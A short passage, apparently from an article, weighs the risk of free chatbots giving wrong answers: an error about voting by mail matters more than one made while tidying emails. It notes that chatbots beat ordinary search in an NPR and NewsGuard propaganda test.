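Even that wouldn't show who is worse off, because that depends on what people ask and what they would have used instead. One wrong answer about voting by mail could make someone miss a deadline, while a person who uses free ChatGPT every day to tidy up emails runs little risk of learning a false fact. Chatbots did better than ordinary search in NPR and NewsGuard's propaganda test, so some people who switch to a free chatbot may end up better informed.
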